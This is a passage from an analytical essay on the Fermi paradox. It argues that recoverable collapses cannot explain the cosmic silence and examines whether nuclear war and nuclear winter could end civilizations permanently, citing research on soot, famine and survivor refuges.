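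It is also quite possible that m is zero. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox looks severe only because people put a single best guess into each factor of the Drake equation and then treat the product as known. Alexander illustrated the mistake in *SSC Journal Club*, a review of their paper on Slate Star Codex. Suppose God tosses a coin and makes ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but half the time there are none, so an empty sky shouldn't surprise anyone.

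Sandberg and colleagues give a numerical example that is closer to the Drake equation. The chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10^−44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

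"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates the uncertainty in N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, in two ways. The first repeatedly draws one published estimate for each factor of the Drake equation and multiplies them. The average N was 53 million, but 30% of the results were below one. The second uses the researchers' own judgement of how little science can say about each factor. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain, with a plausible range of at least 200 orders of magnitude. This time the average was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the probability that N is below one was 52%.

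N differs from m because it counts only the civilizations that exist now. If civilizations are short-lived, N can be small even though a great many have existed. But an empty galaxy is plausible here even if civilizations last a long time. When Sandberg and colleagues set lifetime and every other factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, they still found a 41% probability that N is below one.

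This uncertainty makes a 90% danger a poor explanation for the silence. If m is zero, the silence needs no such explanation. If m is above 28, the chance that every civilization fails is less than 5%. The danger is therefore useful as an explanation only if m lies between one and 28, which would be quite a coincidence when m could fall anywhere across so many orders of magnitude. A danger that spared only one civilization in a million could account for silence with m as high as about three million.

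Sandberg and colleagues also worked out which factors we should revise after observing the silence. They used Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards possibilities that make the observation more likely. After they accounted for nobody having settled our part of the galaxy, their median estimate for the share of suitable planets with life fell by a factor of about 10^37, while their median for L hardly moved. They concluded that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. They also wrote that a self-destruction rate of 99% "would do little to resolve the paradox".

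Their result depends on how little we know about the origin of life. They note that the conclusion could change if science narrowed the uncertainty about all the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude. There are already hints that life starts easily. Wilman and colleagues report signs of life on Earth more than 3.8 billion years ago, fairly soon after the first evidence of abundant liquid water. Bostrom's point about observers limits what we can infer from this early start. An independent origin of life on Mars would be far better evidence that life starts easily.

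Such a discovery would make some kind of late filter more likely, but a danger that destroys 90% of civilizations still wouldn't explain the paradox. The discovery would suggest that m is larger, and the larger m is, the greater the share of civilizations a late filter has to stop.

### Whether we would see an expanding civilization

Wilman and colleagues report that some astronomers dispute the second step of the argument and reject the idea of a Great Filter altogether, because the search for other civilizations has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues disagree, because the last step on Hanson's evolutionary path is a colonization explosion, which we would readily have detected by now.

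Both sides have a point, because some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that another civilization with radio equipment like ours could detect our typical emissions only within about 60 light years. An infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies is more informative about large engineering works. It found no galaxy in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight.

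Starting from their 52%, Sandberg and colleagues calculated how far each observation should raise the probability that we are alone in the galaxy:

| Observation | Probability that we are alone in the galaxy |
|---|---|
| None taken into account | 52% |
| No civilizations found around 1,000 nearby stars | 53% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in the infrared survey | 66% |
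| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% |

The Fermi paradox rests almost entirely on the absence of interstellar settlers, because we could easily miss a civilization that survived but stayed on its own planet.

Hart thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if settlers had started out too recently to reach us. He allowed two million years for a civilization to cross the galaxy, about 1/5,000 of the galaxy's age. The first space travellers would have had to emerge less than two million years before us, after some 5,000 such periods had passed without any. Ćirković adds that Earthlike planets in the galaxy are on average about 1.9 billion years older than the Earth, so most potential civilizations had far more time than they needed to reach us.

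Hanson gave several reasons we would notice settlers nearby. A fairly small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would visibly change its light. Advanced settlers might take stars apart within a million years of arriving. They might leave some regions wild, like our nature reserves, but they would have to guard these regions against poachers, and the rest of the galaxy would still look different. Since our galaxy looks much like its neighbours, it can hardly be one large reserve among galaxies that others have rebuilt.

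He also listed ways in which this could be wrong. Travel between the stars may be much harder than it looks, even for machines. Or advanced life may mainly settle dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of a galaxy's mass, and leave ordinary stars alone. We can include such doubts in the formula. If s is the chance that expansion is impossible or invisible for everyone, the chance of silence becomes

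s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)^m

Suppose s, the probability that expansion is impossible or invisible, is 10%. The chance of silence is then at least 10%, even if there are a billion civilizations and a large share of them avoid disaster. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that nearly all civilizations meet with disaster. The possibility that expansion is impossible or invisible doesn't support nuclear war or climate change as the explanation, because the sky would then be just as quiet if every civilization avoided both.

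### Shared causes

The multiplication in (1 − p)^m is valid only if the civilizations' fates are independent. If something makes them fail together, silence is much more likely.

Brin made this requirement a standard for judging explanations and called it non-exclusiveness. The lecturer summarizes it as the idea that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Ćirković restates it as a preference for explanations that need few separate causes. A nuclear war that destroyed one old civilization would not explain the silence of the others. Nuclear war could explain the whole silence if all of them destroyed themselves this way, but many local causes would have to happen to produce the same result. Ćirković thinks this coincidence unlikely because political and social developments on different planets are unconnected.

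He contrasts nuclear war with gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, intense beams of radiation from exploding or merging stars. One burst can harm life on many planets at once. Wilman and colleagues put the lethal range at thousands of light years, compared with about 30 for an ordinary supernova. If one burst sets back a thousand planets, their failures count as one event in the formula. But the beams are only a few degrees wide, so it would take many bursts to affect a large continuous part of the galaxy.

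A destructive civilization could also be a shared cause. In Brin's "deadly probes" scenario, one civilization releases self-copying machines that seek out and destroy the rest. Ćirković reports that Brin considered this one of only two explanations that fit both the observations and the principle of non-exclusiveness. The scenario requires only one destructive civilization, whereas nuclear war, as usually imagined, would have to destroy each civilization separately.

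Civilizations might also fail in the same way without any contact, if the same laws of nature put them all in the same position. This is the best case for a universal danger. NCSE's *If You Can't Stand the Heat, Get Out of the Universe*, an article from an American science education group, applies it to nuclear war. The article argues that uranium exists everywhere in the universe, so any advanced civilization would inevitably discover fission and learn how to make an atomic bomb. Centauri Dreams' *Drake Equation* argues that environmental limits follow from the physical laws that link a planet to the life on it, so advanced civilizations anywhere must face them at some time.

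These arguments show that the danger may be universal, but the outcome must also be universal to explain the silence. Uranium lets every civilization build a bomb, but it doesn't determine how many rival states there are, who controls the weapons, or whether anyone survives their use. Likewise, every industrial civilization may have to deal with the effects of its energy use, but some could respond earlier or live on planets that are harder to damage. The Centauri Dreams article describes sustainability as probably manageable and collapse through war or accident as the greater concern.

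We can't rule out that some hidden regularity drives every civilization that discovers the bomb to extinction. Suppose the probability of that is 5%. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that we are alone, close to the 41% that Sandberg and colleagues found, and a 60% chance that there are a billion other civilizations, nearly all of which would expand if they survived. The probability of silence is then 43%, which is the 40% chance that we are alone plus the 3% chance that others exist but all are doomed. Since we do observe silence, we should raise the probability of universal doom from 5% to about 12%, and the probability that we are alone from 40% to about 93%.

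## Why a collapse followed by recovery explains nothing

The calculations so far assume that a civilization either fails or expands. One that collapses has done neither as long as there are survivors to rebuild it. Their descendants may need thousands of years to return to our stage, but they then get another chance to expand. Such setbacks could explain the silence only if they added up to hundreds of millions or even billions of years.

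Bostrom argued that if a social collapse sets a civilization back by a few hundred or a few thousand years, the delay is far too short to matter. Some planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so their inhabitants could have failed a thousand times and still arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. Hanson similarly told Elizabeth Howell for her 2014 article, *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space*, that if the survivors of a natural disaster took 10,000 years to return to civilization, "that's hardly a blink of an eye".

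The two remarks combine into a simple sum:

1,000 collapses × 10,000 years = 10 million years

Earthlike planets are on average about 1.9 billion years older than Earth, according to an estimate that Ćirković cites. A thousand collapses, with recoveries of about 10,000 years each, would use up about 0.5% of that head start. Settling the galaxy at 1% of the speed of light, with stops to build new probes, would take about another 20 million years. If each recovery instead took 100,000 years, roughly as long as anatomically modern humans took to build an industrial society, a thousand recoveries would take 100 million years, or about 5% of the head start. To use up all of it, each recovery would have to last 1.9 million years, several times as long as our species has existed.

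The argument depends on recovery being possible, but how long it takes hardly matters for the Fermi paradox. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates whether a society can recover from how long recovery takes, and notes that a society's essential capacities may stay reduced for centuries while recovery is still possible.

### Why the frequency of collapse drops out

Suppose that each time a civilization reaches our stage, one of three things happens. It expands, with probability s. It fails permanently, with probability e, through extinction or some other condition it can never escape. Otherwise it collapses, recovers and tries again, with probability c = 1 − s − e.

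The chance of expanding on the first attempt is s. The chance of collapsing once and then expanding is c × s, the chance of collapsing twice and then expanding is c² × s, and so on. Adding them all up gives

s + cs + c²s + ... = s / (1 − c) = s / (s + e)

The chance of eventual expansion depends only on the ratio of s to e, not on how often civilizations collapse. If s is 10% and e is 1%, 89% of rises end in collapse, but the chance of eventual expansion is 10/11, or 91%. The average civilization needs about nine attempts and, at 10,000 years per collapse, loses about 80,000 years. If s and e were both a hundred times smaller, more than 99.8% of rises would end in collapse, but the chance of eventual expansion would still be 91%, after an average delay of about nine million years.

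Only the ratio of e, the chance of permanent failure, to s, the chance of expansion, matters here. With a billion civilizations in the galaxy, the share that expand can't be much above three in a billion, so permanent failure would have to be about 300 million times as likely as expansion. Frequent collapses followed by recovery don't raise that ratio.

This result assumes that a civilization can try as often as it needs to. Time is limited, but a head start of 1.9 billion years allows 190,000 cycles of 10,000 years. If permanent failure is rare enough to ignore and s, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is tiny, the civilization's pass rate is about 190,000 × s. Keeping that rate at three in a billion would require s to be below two in a hundred trillion. Recovery therefore makes the silence harder to explain, because the same civilization has to fail again and again.

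Resources might run out long before time does. If a planet can support at most K attempts, the chance of expansion becomes

s / (s + e) × (1 − c^K)

and the frequency of collapse matters again. With s at 10% and e at 1%, the results are:

| Attempts the planet allows | Chance of eventual expansion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 82% |
| No limit | 91% |

The chance never falls below s, because every civilization gets a first attempt. If it gets only one, every collapse is permanent, and collapse and extinction together stop 90% of civilizations, which is far too few to keep a crowded galaxy quiet.

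Later attempts may also be harder than the first. If s halves after every collapse, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, while e stays at 1%, the chance of eventual expansion falls from 91% to about 19%. That is still far too high to explain an empty galaxy.

### Civilizations that switch on and off

Repeated collapse somewhat affects radio searches, because a collapsed civilization probably isn't transmitting. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated ten possible futures for human civilization over 1,000 years to find each future's duty cycle, the share of the time that a civilization is technologically active.

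In their model, technology grows by a fixed amount each year while a stock of resources shrinks. The civilization collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades, and starts again with a fraction of its original resources. They ran each future 200 times with slightly different numbers. Three of the futures avoided collapse in most or all runs, and the other seven collapsed in every run. One of the seven, an authoritarian world short of resources, averaged almost ten collapses per run. The duty cycles ranged from 0.38 to 1.

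Blanco and colleagues suggest replacing L in the Drake equation with the duty cycle multiplied by the length of time considered. They conclude that we may see no signals because civilizations are often inactive, rather than because intelligent life is rare. Their own figures suggest that this is at most a small part of the explanation, since even the lowest duty cycle, 0.38, would reduce Sagan's million civilizations only to 380,000 active ones. Satellites in high orbits could also remain visible for tens of thousands of years after a collapse, and Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that fragile civilizations become a weaker explanation of the silence if many technologies leave such lasting traces. They also left settlement of the galaxy out of the model, so it doesn't apply to the absence of settlers, which is stronger evidence than the absence of signals.

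The model also isn't evidence that civilizations recover, because recovery is built into its equations. Every collapsed civilization recovers, typically after 20 to 100 years. Blanco and colleagues say they chose the collapse and recovery figures to be consistent with each scenario and did not base them on observation.

The model is more useful for showing how a recovery can be too weak to matter for the Fermi paradox. The future with the lowest duty cycle, a low-impact society called "Living with the Land", starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it first collapses after 240 years. It keeps a fifth of its technology, lies dormant for a century, and then restarts with only 60 units, which last 24 years. The pattern then repeats. With these figures, its technology never returns even to its starting level. The society keeps recovering in the model's sense, but it has no prospect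 of building starships, so for the Fermi paradox it has failed permanently.

The ten futures come from an earlier paper with the same main title, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024). In one, a civilization swings between growth and collapse, and that paper also leaves open how many swings it could go through. The delay argument works only if at least some recoveries return to our stage.

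### Would anyone survive?

The first requirement is that people survive. In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher with funding from the Forethought Foundation, examined whether a collapse of civilization would lead directly to human extinction. By collapse she meant that nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, stop working for more than six months. She considered three catastrophes of increasing severity:

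| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She took these death tolls as starting points and did not try to estimate how likely a war or pandemic would be to cause them.

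Extinction would take extreme losses because few people are needed to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez put the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to do so, at 100 to 1,000 people, though an even smaller group might succeed. She noted that the world's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Food would be the most urgent problem. In the mildest case, the food left in shops and warehouses would feed billions of people for only several months to a year, and Rodriguez expected a period of violent competition for it. The smaller the surviving population, the longer the stocks would last. She thought the remaining people would have from one year to a decade or more to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Many would already know how, since one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. She cited estimates that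 the Earth could support about ten million hunter-gatherers, or as many as three billion subsistence farmers.

The fate of the Franklin expedition gives some reason to doubt that survivors of a collapse would recover. Its members were fit, well trained and well supplied. They died in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit had lived for generations, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replied that survivors of a collapse would have libraries, tools and experienced farmers to learn from. She looked through a popular survival handbook and found almost all of the information that would have saved such expeditions.

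Her main argument is similar to the one about civilizations in the galaxy. Survivors would probably live in many scattered groups, and humanity would die out only if every group did. Take the worst of her cases, with 800,000 survivors in 800 groups of 1,000, and suppose that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99^800 ≈ 1 in 3,000

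If the same people lived in 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction would be 45%. Rodriguez considered 99% much too high for a group of that size. At 90%, the probability would be about 1 in 5,000.

As in the galaxy, the calculation could be wrong if one cause affects many groups. A change in the climate would affect every group at once, and a single drought or epidemic might reach everybody if only one small region remained habitable. Rodriguez was also unsure whether frightened survivors would avoid each other for so long that their groups stayed too small. She guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These judgements are rough, since she spent ten hours or less on each question behind them. But if they are roughly right, extinction is likely only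 if a collapse kills all but a tiny fraction of humanity.

### Could they rebuild?

The population would recover quickly by the standards of the delay argument. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of podcast interviews, Rodriguez calculates that a population that lost 90% of its members could recover within about a century if it grew by 2.2% a year, the fastest the world population has ever grown. If only one person in 100,000 survived and the population grew by 1% a year, recovery would take about 1,200 years.

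It is much harder to say whether that population would rebuild an industrial society. Toby Ord, one of Sandberg's co-authors, says in the same collection that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9%, while others think there is a 90% chance of never recovering. He adds that there is little information on the subject. Civilization arose independently more than five times, which suggests that it would do so again. But as his interviewer pointed out, there has been only one industrial revolution, so the same reasoning does not extend to industry.

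David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, is fairly optimistic about recovery but doesn't regard it as certain. He can imagine a disaster that wipes out the grass family, which includes wheat and maize. He also wonders whether the trauma might favour people who don't trust strangers, which would make large societies hard to rebuild.

In a second analysis, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) considered whether survivors could repeat both the agricultural and the industrial revolutions. She concluded that they could, though possibly much more slowly than the first time, since they would have fewer resources and would have to relearn a great deal. She has since labelled this work outdated and now thinks its conclusion was too optimistic.

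The argument about the silence doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose a billion civilizations all collapse before they can expand, and 90% never recover, as the pessimists estimate. The other 100 million do recover, and if only one in ten of those then expanded, there would be ten million expanding civilizations.

Ord's standard for an existential catastrophe is much lower. He counts a collapse as one if the survivors are more likely to go extinct than to rebuild civilization. A collapse with a 40% chance of recovery would meet that standard, but it could not explain the silence.

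### Hoyle's single attempt

The British astronomer Fred Hoyle gave the best reason to think that recovery might be impossible almost everywhere. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, he argued that we have used up, or soon will, the coal, oil and high-grade metal ores without which no species could go from primitive conditions to advanced technology. "This is a one-shot affair," he wrote, and he thought the same would be true of every other planetary system.

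Hoyle's argument applies to every civilization, unlike most explanations based on war and politics. Any civilization would use the richest and most accessible deposits first, wherever it lived and however it governed itself. If he is right, a collapse doesn't have to cause extinction to end that planet's prospects.

Metals are the weakest part of his case. Mining moves them from the ground into buildings, machines and rubbish dumps, often in a much purer form than the original ore. Survivors could collect iron and copper from abandoned cities, though corrosion would ruin some of it over time. Other materials are harder to recover, such as the phosphate fertilizer that farmers scatter over huge areas.

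Fuel is the harder problem. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilization, thinks survivors would struggle to get much oil. But he told 80,000 Hours that plenty of coal remains, some of it shallow enough for open-cast mining. A collapse soon would therefore leave more fuel than Hoyle assumed, although one in a century or two might not.

Dartnell also considered how people could manage without coal. Charcoal can replace coal for smelting metal, and Brazil already makes a large share of its steel that way. A smaller population would need less farmland, and forests would grow back over the abandoned fields within a decade or two. Water and wind could supply power, as they did in the Middle Ages, and anyone who understood magnets and copper wire could attach a generator to a windmill.

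It isn't clear how far these substitutes could go. A growing population would need the land for food again. Britain had already cut down the forests near its towns by Elizabethan times, and the rising price of wood helped push people towards coal. Dartnell thought a society could "maybe" industrialize without fossil fuels, but expected it to be extremely difficult, according to Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. Much also depends on how much knowledge survives, because a ruined aqueduct is of little use to a society that can't maintain one.

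A civilization that can recover from one collapse might not be able to recover from a tenth. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares resources to the apples on a tree. Each civilization picks the lowest fruit, so the next one needs a taller ladder. The essay's main concern is that a collapse may lower the chance of eventually settling other stars, even if industry returns. One reader objected that the comparison mostly shows why rebuilding would be hard, since people who have rebuilt the tall ladders can reach the fruit as well as their predecessors could.

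Slow development could still be dangerous in itself. The same reader preferred to write the essay's model as (1 − r)^N, the chance of getting through N years without a catastrophe if the risk each year is r. If r is 1%, a society that needs 200 years to go from dangerous weapons to safety in space has a 13% chance of making it, and one that needs 400 years has less than a 2% chance. Scarce fuel might therefore reduce s considerably on later attempts by slowing them down.

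None of this affects the first attempt, which each civilization makes with its planet's resources intact. If Hoyle is right, a collapse is permanent, but to explain the paradox, something else must still cause one on nearly every planet before anyone expands. Planets also differ, and one with ten times as much accessible coal as the Earth could support more attempts. A species that first industrialized without fossil fuels could presumably do so again.

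Hoyle himself came to think that very few intelligent species succeed. His later article *The Emergence of Intelligence in the Universe* argues that competition produces intelligence, so intelligent animals are always aggressive and must all eventually face a crisis like ours. He suggested that nature makes many attempts because so few of them work. But he was thinking about radio messages, and he doubted that travel between the stars was practical. If it were, even very few successful species would be enough to break the silence, because, as Hoyle wrote, the first species capable of such travel would probably spread throughout the galaxy.

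### After extinction, another species

Hoyle made his argument about fuel in reply to people who expected another species to take over if humans failed. Hanson is more hopeful about such a successor. He told Howell that modestly intelligent animals evolved into humans in only a few million years, so if a disaster killed every human but left animals with big brains, intelligence might return fairly soon. This fits poorly with the view, which he has also reported, that human-like tool use was an evolutionary accident.

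A successor would have one advantage over human survivors, because the Earth would have had time to replace the fuel and ores we used. Coal can form within tens of millions of years, and much of the coal mined in Wyoming is only about 60 million years old. The movement of the Earth's crust also creates and exposes new ores. Hoyle's limit of one attempt is therefore much more plausible for the next 10,000 years than for the next 100 million.

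*Fruit picking as an existential risk* estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for about 600 million more years. At Zubrin's rate of one new technological species every 20 million years, that is enough time for 30 of them. If only microbes survived a disaster, though, the Earth would probably become uninhabitable before anything could build a radio, because Hanson estimates that multicellular animals and brains each took roughly a billion years to appear. Planets around smaller, longer-lived stars may have more time.

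Where successor species do arise, they make the silence harder to explain, because each counts as another civilization in the formula for the chance of silence. If a billion planets each produced 30 technological species in turn, there would be 30 billion chances for expansion, and the highest tolerable pass rate would fall from three in a billion to one in ten billion.

*An argument as to why the great filter may be behind us* (2014), a post on a scientist's blog, argues that if intelligent species usually destroy themselves and others evolve to replace them, we should expect to find the remains of earlier civilizations on Earth, because we would be unlikely to be the first in a long series. If a typical planet has 30 technological species over its lifetime, for instance, only one in 30 is the first on its planet.

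The absence of ruins is weak evidence against a long cycle of destruction and replacement. Geological processes could have erased the traces of a brief civilization from hundreds of millions of years ago. Complex animals have also existed for only about 500 million years, and large brains are much more recent, so there may not have been time for an earlier species to rise and destroy itself.

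## Nuclear war tested as an explanation

Nuclear war can explain the Fermi paradox only if it ends a civilization for good and nearly every civilization fights such a war before it expands.

Explosions alone would probably leave billions of people alive. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the subject since the 1980s, thinks they could kill hundreds of millions and fallout about a tenth as many, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford University lecture announcement. But environmental damage and social breakdown could ruin world farming, which might kill ten times as many people as the explosions. Total deaths would then approach the population of the planet, so humanity's survival depends mostly on whether people would have enough food.

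### How nuclear winter works

In 2021 the US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the environmental effects of nuclear war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) follows the chain of causes from the first explosion to the loss of food:

1. The heat of an explosion ignites materials several kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, with a strong column of hot air rising from it.
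2. The fires produce soot, which consists mainly of black carbon and absorbs sunlight.
3. The hot air carries the soot upwards. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the soot and the air around it, which makes the smoke rise further. Scientists call this lofting.
4. High winds spread the soot around the world, and less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly, the oceans cool slowly, and rainfall patterns change within about two weeks.
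5. Crops fail in the cold and dark, even in countries far from the war.

The third step largely determines how bad the famine is. Soot that stays low causes a few weeks of bad weather, while the same amount in the stratosphere could spoil several harvests in a row.

The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not consider fallout. They concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step and is especially large for the fires at the start and people's reactions at the end.

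### The dispute over soot

*Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions* (1983) was the first major study of the whole chain. It is known as TTAPS after the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, who simulated wars of many sizes, with a 5,000-megaton war as the standard case. In many of the larger wars, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons exploded over major cities might bring months of frost. But the TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out the heat that winds carry from the oceans to the land. Three-dimensional models later in the 1980s produced milder cooling.

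Sagan's next forecast failed. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and he warned that the smoke might cause a regional version of nuclear winter and disrupt the Asian monsoon. *The Fears Are Confirmed* (Andreev 2026), an article for the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, reports that the smoke absorbed 75–80% of the sunlight over the region but stayed below about 6,100 metres and soon washed out. Critics of nuclear winter expect smoke from burning cities to behave the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because hundreds of separate well fires don't combine into one large column of hot air as a firestorm does.

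Forest fires in British Columbia provided better evidence for lofting. In August 2017 they sent smoke up to about 12 km, and within two months it had risen to 23 km, according to CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado. Smoke that gets high enough can therefore climb much further without more heat from the fire. It is less clear how much smoke from a burning city would get that high.

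Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, studied that question in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They took an earlier scenario in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, and simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 km. The effects on global temperature were small and lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

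Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected in a published comment that Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had modelled an area with too little to burn, based on a suburb of Atlanta, so no firestorm formed. A dense Indian or Pakistani city might burn very differently. When Reisner's team placed five million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their climate model gave much the same cooling as earlier studies. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the fires, and much less about how soot affects the climate once it is high in the atmosphere.

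New evidence may come from Hiroshima. The navigator of the *Enola Gay*, the plane that dropped the bomb, wrote a note in its log 97 minutes after the explosion, and Andreev reports that researchers have used it to calculate how high the smoke rose. But Hiroshima in 1945 was largely a city of wooden houses, and the National Academies warn that old urban fires may be a poor guide to modern ones because building materials and fire safety have changed.

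The National Academies did not say which side is right. They proposed that future studies model four wars, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and recommended that several research groups run the same cases and compare their results. They also noted that some earlier studies had assumed a country would use its whole arsenal, while about half is more likely. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) described scientists as divided. According to CISAC, no US agency had started the recommended research by October 2026.

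In December 2024, the UN General Assembly created its own panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. The panel is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. One of its deputy chairs, the doctor and Nagasaki survivor Masao Tomonaga, hopes to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", as The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reported after the panel's first meeting. The panel was still at work in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international organization of scientists who work on disarmament.

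### From soot to famine

The dispute over soot matters less for the Fermi paradox than for policy. If people would survive even the worst standard scenario, it makes little difference here whether that scenario is too severe.

In this scenario, a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Coupe and colleagues simulated it in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019), using a climate model in which soot particles could grow and fall out. They compared the results with a 2007 simulation of the same war, which *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) describes as the first of its kind to include a full ocean model and run for a decade. In the newer model, the soot cleared faster but the Earth cooled more in the first few years. In both models, average global temperatures fell by more than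 7 °C, and much of the Northern Hemisphere was below freezing in summer.

Xia and colleagues then estimated how many people would starve. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), they fed the results of climate simulations into models of crops and fisheries, and added estimates for livestock. They assumed that international trade in food stops. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on what it still produced:

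| Soot, in millions of tonnes | Weapons used | People killed directly | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
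| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the worst case, the world's crops would provide about 90% fewer calories within three or four years. But about a billion people, out of the world population of 6.7 billion that Xia and colleagues used, would still have food at the end of the second year.

That number could be too low or too high. Fewer people might die if they rationed food, ate unusual foods or resumed trade, or if the fires produced much less soot. More might die if farmers couldn't get fuel, fertilizer and machinery, which the study assumed they could. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, argues that even a limited war could bring down power, water and trade far from the fighting. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and a leading defender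 of the nuclear winter theory, told a meeting in April 2026 that starvation could kill most of humanity, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026).

### Where people could survive

The biologists who worked with Sagan in 1983 thought extinction would require the damage to reach the Southern Hemisphere. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that parts of that hemisphere would do fairly well. In their model, Australia gets almost half its calories from wheat once trade stops, and its wheat harvests shrink only a little or even grow, because cooler weather suits the crop there.

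In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson assessed which island nations could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then compared those nations on broader measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best.

A closer study of New Zealand found serious weaknesses. The country could grow enough food, but its energy supply is precarious, and it can't manufacture many essential parts. Without trade, its society might break down quickly.

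A breakdown would be terrible for New Zealanders, but it would not necessarily end humanity. Even if 98% of the country's roughly five million people died, about 100,000 would remain, which is above the level at which Rodriguez thought extinction likely. The other refuges would also have survivors.

Ultraviolet light might be the worst threat to such refuges, and it would come years after the war. The hot soot destroys ozone in the stratosphere but at first also shades the ground, and it clears before the ozone recovers. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated the 150-million-tonne case in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*. In their simulation, ozone loss peaks at about 75% globally and 65% in the tropics, and the tropical ultraviolet index exceeds 35 six to ten years after the war. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme.

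Xu and colleagues calculate the time to sunburn by dividing the dose that reddens the skin by the strength of the radiation. One unit on the index equals 0.025 watts per square metre, weighted for its effect on skin. For white skin that burns easily, which reddens after a dose of 250 to 400 joules per square metre, the time at an index of 35 is

250 to 400 ÷ (35 × 0.025) ≈ 290 to 460 seconds

That is about five to eight minutes. Very dark skin would take about 17 to 29 minutes. Farming would be miserable, but people could cover up or work at dawn and dusk.

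Skin cancer would kill very few people by comparison. Xu and colleagues estimate up to 75,000 extra deaths over the century after a war that produced five million tonnes of soot. After the larger war, they found about 17,000 fewer deaths than normal, because the shade in the early years would prevent more deaths than the later exposure would cause. These estimates are based on the population of 2000, exclude deaths from the war and famine, and assume that people don't change their habits.

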